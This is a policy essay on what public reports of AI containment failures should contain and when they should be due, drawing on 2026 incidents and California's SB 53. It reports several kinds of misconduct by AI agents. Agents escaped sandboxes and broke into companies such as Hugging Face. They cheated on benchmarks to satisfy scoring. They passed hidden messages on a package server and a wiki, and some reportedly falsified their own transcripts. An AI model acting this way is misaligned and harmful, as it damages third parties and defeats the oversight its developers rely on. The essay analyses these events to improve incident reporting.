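# What public reports of AI containment failures should contain, and when they should be due

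## What is an AI containment failure, and who might be told about one?

An AI containment failure occurs when an AI system acts outside the technical limits its developer set, whether or not harm follows. In the best-known case, from July 2026, models that the developer OpenAI was testing in a closed computing environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic and a British government testing body published accounts of incidents in their own tests.

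Companies currently decide for themselves what to report after such an event, when, and how, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. That leaves open what a developer should have to tell the public, how soon, and how it should correct a mistaken account.

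### Agents, sandboxes and evaluations

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. While a plain chatbot produces text for a person to read, an agent combines a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and ordinary software (the "scaffolding") that passes the model's proposed actions to the tools and returns the results to the model as new input. This cycle can repeat for a long time with nobody watching. In the incidents that Anthropic has described, single runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

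An agent has many parts, so readers learn fairly little about what happened from the model's name alone. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a September 2026 paper on security reporting for agents, lists what a full description may need: the agent's functions and permissions, the state of its memory, its tools and their versions, the data it could reach, its connections to other agents and the messages they exchanged, logs, and the code itself.

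Much of this ends up in the transcript, the stored record of what an agent was told, reasoned, did and received in one run. Ezell and colleagues, who call it an activity log, say it should cover the prompts, any web pages or other outside material, the model's written reasoning, its actions and its final output, with timestamps. Investigators most want to read the written reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the model's behaviour.

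A sandbox is a computing environment meant to stop a system under training or test from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions while restricting what code it can run and whether the effects can reach the outside world. Software enforces these restrictions. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who once audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect systems from the internet. Khlaaf calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" by comparison. Many sandboxes also have a deliberate opening, such as the one in OpenAI's that let agents install software packages.

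A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and developers usually run one before release. The evaluations behind the 2026 incidents tested hacking skill. In a common format called "capture the flag", the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text.

Developers run these tests with some safeguards switched off so that they can measure what the model itself can do. A model on public sale usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes in and out and block dangerous requests. If a classifier blocks the hacking, the evaluator learns that the classifier works but very little about the model behind it. OpenAI (2026) explains that it leaves its production classifiers off in order to estimate its models' maximal capabilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*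 (2026) gives the same reason, and notes that the company's models kept their safety training, which shapes how the model itself responds. With safeguards removed, the sandbox has to prevent the harm they would have blocked, and the Anthropic paper states that testing this way is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

Containment also has to hold under strain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that hacking tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. This makes them the kind of test most likely to find any gap in containment.

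### What counts as a containment failure

From the victim's side, a containment failure can look exactly like a human break-in. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, Booth reports. The difference lies at the other end: no person chose the target or directed the attack, and the organisation running the agent may be as surprised as the victim. Ordinary misuse differs for the same reason, since there a person deliberately turns a model to a harmful purpose. (Mixed cases exist. An outsider can plant text that hijacks somebody else's agent, a trick called prompt injection, and the hijacked agent may then exceed its limits.)

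A containment failure occurs when an AI system acts outside its limits, whether or not any data is exposed. If someone also obtains records they had no right to, the same event is also a data breach.

A harder distinction is between a model that defeats a barrier and one that passes through a gap left by mistake. OpenAI's test environment gave its models no direct internet access, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, the model had no internet access according to its instructions, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, classifies these separately, as "containment exploitation" and "evaluation misconfiguration". Anthropic argued at first that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure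 of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend.

Any report should include the distinction, because readers can use it to judge whether to worry more about the model's abilities or about the people configuring the test. But it is a poor reason to leave an event unreported. In both cases the developer meant the test to be cut off from the internet, the agent reached the internet anyway, and other organisations' systems were harmed. In the trade press, SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) also called the Anthropic incidents containment failures.

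The British case is borderline. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the government, had given its agents internet access on purpose. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no model escaped a sandbox. On a strict reading that is right, because the agents went beyond the scope of their task but no technical limit kept them off the internet. Still, it would be odd for a reporting rule to cover Anthropic's open connection and exclude AISI's just because it was deliberate. Miner describes another borderline case, in which an agent stays inside its sandbox and writes a file that a trusted program outside later runs.

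Existing definitions differ on whether a failure must cause harm to count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires harm to have occurred. The broader approach includes near misses, which are failures that caused no serious harm but could have. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

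They also ask when one incident ends and the next begins. In the 2026 disclosures, Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organisation. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs as one incident. The two totals can't be meaningfully compared because Anthropic and AISI counted incidents differently.

### Who a report is for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out four choices in designing a reporting system: which events to report, what information to give, who must or may report, and who receives the report. The choice of recipient affects the others because the three main audiences need reports for different purposes.

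A regulator may have to warn other companies, bring in investigators or restrict a dangerous system, and it can do some of this with little information. A report to a regulator can also stay confidential, so a developer can describe a security flaw in it before the flaw is fixed. In the AISI case, officials including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre received a briefing later the same day, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service. The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

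An affected party needs to protect itself, so its notice should let it work out which of its systems the agent touched and when, what the agent took, and which passwords to change. An explanation of the model's behaviour can come later. For some victims, the notice is the only warning they will get. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Sometimes the victim is also an authority. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and, over two separate months, filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Anthropic reported this to the government itself.

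The public, including customers, journalists, legislators, outside researchers and rival developers, needs to be able to judge a failure and learn from it. The clearest evidence that public reports are useful comes from rival developers, who may have the same weakness. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour, and says it did so because of the disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator would have prompted this search only if the regulator had passed the news on.

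Several experts told Booth in July that they could not tell how severe the Hugging Face incident was, because OpenAI's first account left out how long the agents ran, whether they worked together and what their instructions were. Ezell and colleagues argue that when such information stays inside a company, outsiders cannot analyse the failure or hold the developer to account, and the developer has poor incentives to share what it finds.

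### Five moments in an incident

Any reporting deadline must run from a specified moment, and an incident has several possible ones. The *start* is when the agent first acts outside its limits. The *first signal* is the earliest trace that someone could have noticed, such as an automated alert or a complaint. *Recognition* is when someone at the organisation understands what the signal means. The *judgement of seriousness* is the decision that the event is serious enough to report, and *publication* is when the public can read about it.

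Larch, an invented developer, is testing an agent in a sandbox that is supposed to have no internet access. On 3 March the agent finds a way out and logs in to a server belonging to a small accounting firm. Two days later a monitor flags unusual traffic, and the engineer on duty closes the alert as a glitch. On 16 March a colleague reading the transcript for other reasons realises that the server is real, but the agent appears to have seen only a list of file names. By 20 March Larch's security chief has reviewed the logs, found that the agent copied 300 client records, and rated the incident serious. Larch publishes an account on 30 April.

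| Moment | At Larch | Date | A 15-day deadline counted from here would end on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Agent leaves the sandbox | 3 March | 18 March |
| First signal | Monitor flags odd traffic | 5 March | 20 March |
| Recognition | Colleague sees that the server is real | 16 March | 31 March |
| Judgement of seriousness | Security chief finds the copied records | 20 March | 4 April |
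| Publication | Larch posts its account | 30 April | n/a |

A 15-day deadline would fall on 18 March if counted from the start of the incident, leaving Larch two days to report the problem after understanding it. If the 15 days were counted from Larch's judgement that the incident was serious, the deadline would fall on 4 April, but Larch could postpone it by delaying that judgement.

The gaps in real incidents have been both long and short. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents getting disallowed internet access in late May, but the company did not connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on 28 July, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Official forms do not yet record these differences well. The European Commission's template has fields for a start date, an end date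 and a detection date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it formally defines none of them. The "end" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

Better automated alarms alone would not close the gap either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. More alerts also mean more work for whoever has to decide which ones are serious. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios story relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*.

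### Early or accurate, full or safe

If Larch had published its account on 17 March, the accounting firm could have changed its passwords six weeks sooner, but the public would have read the false claim that the agent copied no client records. The account was correct by 30 April, but that was very late for the firm.

Anthropic ran into this problem. It published its July report six days after identifying the incidents. In a later and much longer assessment, it wrote that because it wanted to disclose quickly, it had relied on a search method that missed some transcripts and therefore a fourth incident. It also withdrew its confident statement that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and again cited time pressure. I find time pressure a more convincing explanation for the missed incident than for the withdrawn statement.

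 Haste can explain a missed transcript, but a company in a hurry can still write that it does not yet know.

A full account of how an agent got in also shows other attackers how to do the same, at least until the software's owner fixes the flaw. Transcripts can also contain passwords, personal data and the names of victims who would rather stay anonymous. In July Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations concerned. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and storing complete ones for investigators who ask.

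Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether a cut protects a victim or the developer. One remedy is to have an outsider see the original. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to OpenAI's premises for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

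Reporting to each audience separately makes some of this easier. Larch could have sent the accounting firm a two-line warning on 16 March without knowing how many records the agent had copied, and it could have described the flaw to a regulator in confidence. The public report is harder because readers need it to be prompt enough to act on, accurate enough to trust and detailed enough to learn from, but attackers can read it too.

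## What did developers disclose about the 2026 incidents, and when?

OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, one day after it linked its own models to the break-in and eight weeks after a team at the company first saw agents with forbidden internet access. More facts came out in stages until 26 August, with those about missed warnings coming last.

### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

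Most of what the public knows about May, June and early July comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not access a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, which turned the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the same server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

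OpenAI had therefore had at least one containment failure by the end of May. It told the public ten weeks later.

The next signal came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that the agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet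 on 8 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July were not aware of the message board or its significance. But the 27 June responders had found it eight days before the second alert, and the other team had seen it in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### Hugging Face reports first

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected them and shut them out, then publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

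Hugging Face published its short report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who had attacked it. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but that it could not tell which model powered the agents. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It also said that an automated system built on language models had detected the attack by sorting through security signals and connecting the relevant ones. It dated the attack only to "earlier this week".

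Hugging Face disclosed a lot for a report published three days after the attack ended, and readers could use it safely because the company separated what it knew from what it didn't know.

It also led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems. On 20 July, responders searched files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking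 for help with a clean-up that Hugging Face had already done.

OpenAI might well have made the link without that exchange, since it already had the stolen credentials. But the confirmation came from Hugging Face, the victim, which could give it only because it had noticed something wrong.

### The first post, 21 July

In its post the next day, OpenAI outlined the cause. Its models were taking a hacking test with their usual refusals reduced. They found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI named one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released publicly that month, and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". The only affected party it named was Hugging Face, which had already identified itself. OpenAI called the findings preliminary.

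The post contained no dates for the intrusion and none of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many agents took part, what instructions they had, or whether they had entered anyone else's systems.

It included one sentence about detection: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." OpenAI had not detected the break-in at Hugging Face, but most readers would conclude that it had, because the sentence comes straight after a description of that break-in. The sentence was accurate about OpenAI's own systems. According to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and nothing connected the two at the time.

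The post also omitted the signals from late May, 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI had only a day to write it, which excuses gaps in the forensic detail. That is a weaker excuse for omitting the 5 July signal, because the company had opened a security incident that day over the same server and benchmark.

### Calls for detail, and what arrived in late July

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected the complaints that followed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the startup Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its goals, and how it had rationalised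 its behaviour. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted a list of 13 points that included possible collusion between the two models.

Penligent, a security company, published a table of eight things OpenAI had yet to disclose, including the agents' assigned task, what they had accessed, and whether they had altered any of the models that Hugging Face distributes to the public. Hugging Face had provisionally answered the last question on 16 July, when it reported no evidence of tampering, so readers already needed reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face to follow the incident.

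On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the agents' transcripts so that researchers everywhere could study them. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared.

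OpenAI replied that a review was under way. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened. The next day a spokesperson promised a technical report after a review with external advisers, overseen by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but gave no date. Saying that a review was under way was a fair reply to Schulman's questions, since nobody can establish why hundreds of agents acted as they did without reading a great many transcripts. The dates of the attack were much simpler to establish, but the public learned them from the victim.

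Hugging Face published a 23-page technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company wrote that it had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dating from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. It had pieced them together from the agents' logs and its platform's records. Hugging Face also named Anthropic's as the commercial models that had refused to help it analyse the attack, a detail missing from its first report.

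On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. It described the unnamed model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, and identified the flawed software as JFrog's Artifactory. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It did not name those services, saying it would continue to notify their owners directly.

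Reuters nonetheless named Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, reporting that agents had also reached its systems. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face then amended its own post to clarify that the agents had entered an unsecured application run by one of Modal's customers and had not entered Modal's infrastructure. A vague first mention had blurred this distinction, which is important for a cloud provider.

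Release notes from JFrog, a software vendor, gave more detail, listing eight separate vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) pointed readers to them in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* while he waited for OpenAI to explain how its agents had got out.

On 29 July OpenAI named the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as the outside organisations working on the case. It had still not told the public when it first realised its models were responsible.

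### A conference talk and a technical report

Two OpenAI employees disclosed that date on 5 August in a last-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, it was the first time OpenAI executives had spoken publicly about how the attack happened. A video followed the next day.

The talk extended the account back to May. It covered the message board, the agents' first success in reaching the internet, their takeover of the package server in late June, the outage of 4 July and the exchange with Hugging Face on 20 July. But a talk is hard for the general public to use as an incident report. Willison had to build a written timeline from the video, and he was unsure at first whether the speakers meant a training run or an evaluation when they described the events of May. OpenAI's written report later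 made clear that it was a training run. Willison's timeline does not include the internal team's observation in late May or the alert of 27 June. Going by that record, the public now knew what the agents had done in the spring but did not know that people at OpenAI had noticed.

OpenAI disclosed this on 26 August in its 37-page technical report, where it conceded that some of the missed signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those signals. The responders of 27 June had investigated their alert at the time, so OpenAI can't have needed two months of forensic work to find out that the alert existed. Working out how it related to the later break-in may have taken longer.

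The report was much more detailed on the other points than anything before it. OpenAI said that the research prototype had driven most of the attack, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated one of the break-in techniques and copied some private data into a public dataset. It also said that on 19 July agents running on a third model had found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package server.

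The report also disclosed that OpenAI's agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials two months before the intrusion that Hugging Face reported. On 13 May, an agent used one while looking for a file, and on 26 May, other agents used such credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the intrusion.

OpenAI named Modal and JFrog in the report but identified another company only as "Organization 1". The agents had used a customer's account at that company to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to the company.

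The accompanying summary post was OpenAI's first written account to include any of the agents' reasoning. In one excerpt, an agent notes that attacking a third party with a leaked credential is "arguably unauthorized", then returns to its goal. In others, agents read the message board and decline to take part. The excerpts also complicate the motive OpenAI gave in July. Most of the agents already had the answers to their tasks, and kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating.

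OpenAI chose these excerpts itself. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts for the independent review they published the same day, but OpenAI did not release the full set to the public.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also did not disclose the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a developer can use as they are or rewrite. OpenAI did not respond when she asked. This is a serious gap because the models can't be judged fairly without the prompt. They disobeyed if it told them to stay inside the test environment, but if it set no boundary, part of the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

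### Anthropic finds its incidents in old records

OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that led to Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of the search, 23 July, and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments were involved. It published its disclosure on 30 July.

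Anthropic described each of the three incidents separately. In one, the fictional target of the exercise had the same name as a real company. The model broke into the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application.

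Anthropic identified two of the models as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and the third as an internal research model. It named Irregular but none of the three victims. It did not publish the prompts but summarised their most important part. The prompts incorrectly described the model's environment as a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden text.

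Anthropic's report was better than OpenAI's of 21 July on nearly every count, although Anthropic had an easier job. The events were over, it had complete transcripts, and no victim had put pressure on its timing by going public. The weak point is how long the incidents had gone unnoticed, since the earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic did report promptly after detection, but a rule that counted only from detection would miss the three months in which nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had looked.

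The fourth incident took even longer to disclose. It happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic disclosed it in a second report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* dates to Wednesday, 9 September. By then Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

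Anthropic released the transcript of the booby-trapped package incident with its September report, so outsiders could check its reading of at least one case. It also disclosed, as it had not in July, that the model had deleted records as well as copied them at the company that shared the fictional target's name. The company needed to know about the deletion at once, and the public could not properly judge the harm without knowing about it.

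### Meta and Moonshot

Meta disclosed far less. On 5 August a spokesperson confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company during testing. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access and compared the case to those at other companies, according to the statement reproduced in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the model, but the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

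Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta, and her questions are a fair list of what had not been disclosed (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked when Meta first detected the activity, when it notified the victim, whether it told any federal agency, and whether any Meta model had done something similar before. She also requested the full instructions, complete transcripts and a timeline from the model's first unauthorised action to the fix. She set a deadline of 7 September.

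Irregular, the testing company, told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Cyber Daily, which relays those remarks, adds that the model made several changes inside the victim's systems. So one contractor's faulty set-up led to break-ins by two developers' models, and the public heard about them six days apart, with very different levels of detail. If each developer reports only on its own models, nobody is responsible for describing a fault they share.

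An outside firm, rather than the developer, disclosed the Moonshot case. On 6 August Frontier Security, an American research firm, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a test sandbox and reached the internet. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier had run the test itself, using free sandbox software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute was not involved. Once online, the model copied the benchmark's answer key from a public website and read the solution from it, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The case is a near miss because the model did not try to break into any other organisation.

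Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Moonshot would not normally see what happens there, and it hadn't built or configured the sandbox. In such a case, only the tester has the records a useful report would need.

### The incident OpenAI did not report

OpenAI kept another case to itself. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers that anyone could edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had been using the site as another message board. The researchers found roughly 17,000 of their posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

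OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Four days after OpenAI's admission, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the number of websites reached had grown.

On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face break-in. That may well have been true, but readers could not tell from the statement how many smaller incidents there were, or that one involved thousands of posts on a stranger's website.

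OpenAI's explanation was that it had classified the two cases differently. According to the security vendor Paubox, it treated Hugging Face as a security incident, and not purely as a matter of misalignment research, because the agents affected other organisations' systems. But DSEwiki also belonged to somebody else. Its owners had left it open for anyone to edit, so the agents may not have needed to break in, which is a real difference in severity but hardly justifies not telling the public.

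On 5 September, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents, and promised a framework within weeks. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that OpenAI also said the industry lacked clear standards for such disclosures. Anthropic announced a similar plan in its September report, to publish regularly on model behaviour with set criteria for what it reports and when.

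OpenAI has since started a series of short misalignment reports. One describes a September case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. Few companies would write a 37-page post-mortem about an event like that, and a short format makes it easier to publish failures while they are still small. Employees had known about the wiki episode for weeks, so OpenAI could have reported it in such a series before outsiders did.

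The summer's main reports differ most in what they include about victims, instructions and detection. Each event or detection date in the table comes from whichever account eventually gave it.

| Report | Date of event | Date of detection | Date of publication | Affected parties named | Prompt or task given | Detection path given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, first report | 9–13 July | Week of 13 July | 16 July | Itself | Not known to the victim | Yes |
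| OpenAI, first post | Break-in 11–13 July | Alert 19 July, link made 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face | Task in outline, no prompt | One sentence, earlier signals missing |
| OpenAI, technical report | First internet access by 26 May, break-in 11–13 July | Signals in late May, 27 June and 5 July; link made 20 July | 26 August | Hugging Face and Modal; "Organization 1" unnamed | Task described, no prompt | Yes, with missed signals |
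| Anthropic, first report | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | None of three | Task described, prompt paraphrased | Yes, a search of old runs |
| Anthropic, second report (fourth incident) | January | August | 9 September | No | Task described, prompt paraphrased | Yes, including why the first search missed it |
| Meta, spokesperson's statement | Not given | Not given | 5 August | No | Described only as a test | No |
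| Frontier Security on Moonshot's model | During Frontier's test | During Frontier's test | 6 August | No break-in reported | Task in outline | Tester's own observation |

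## What do AI laws require developers to report?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the public about their 2026 incidents, though no AI law required them to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on reporting AI incidents, but developers send those reports to government offices, and the American laws apply mostly to events that have already physically harmed someone. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU required reports on incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

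### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it.

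The statutory definitions, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, cover four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
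- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

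The report can be as short as one paragraph. Under the reporting section, also on CounselStack, it has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer need not name the affected parties, explain how it noticed the incident or identify a cause. Hugging Face's first report contained more than this, even though the company wrote it before it knew who had attacked it.

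A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but this section does not require one, even if the first report turns out to be wrong.

It is also unclear when the 15-day reporting period starts. It runs from "discovering" the incident, a word the statute does not define. A developer might discover an agent's break-in and conclude three weeks later that it meets one of the four definitions. The text doesn't settle which date counts.

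A shorter deadline applies when an incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an agent got loose in a hospital's network, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone before a patient was harmed, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes.

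The public sees almost none of the information in California's incident reports. The reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information that omits anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The section also doesn't require developers to notify victims.

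Members of the public can also file reports through the same mechanism, so Hugging Face could in principle have filed one. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold

The state said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The four definitions largely explain why, although one comes closer to covering the incident than the others.

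The clause on model weights clearly does not apply. The agents took datasets and credentials from Hugging Face, but no public account describes them stealing or altering a frontier model's weights, and nobody died or got hurt.

The agents' conduct qualifies under the catastrophic-risk clause, but the damage was too small. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute lists. The statute counts intangible property, so the loss of data could contribute to the damage total, but that total must exceed $1 billion. The computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI were worth $100 million, a tenth of that threshold.

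OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control clause requires death or bodily injury. Some summaries of the law make the clause broader than it is. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, for example, adds "or loss of property", which appears in neither the statute nor the definition in the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. With those words, the break-in might well have been reportable.

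The deception clause is the closest fit because it doesn't require any injury. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, and it is hard to see that as anything other than deception aimed at monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting, because its test was designed to measure hacking skill, not whether the agents would deceive the company.

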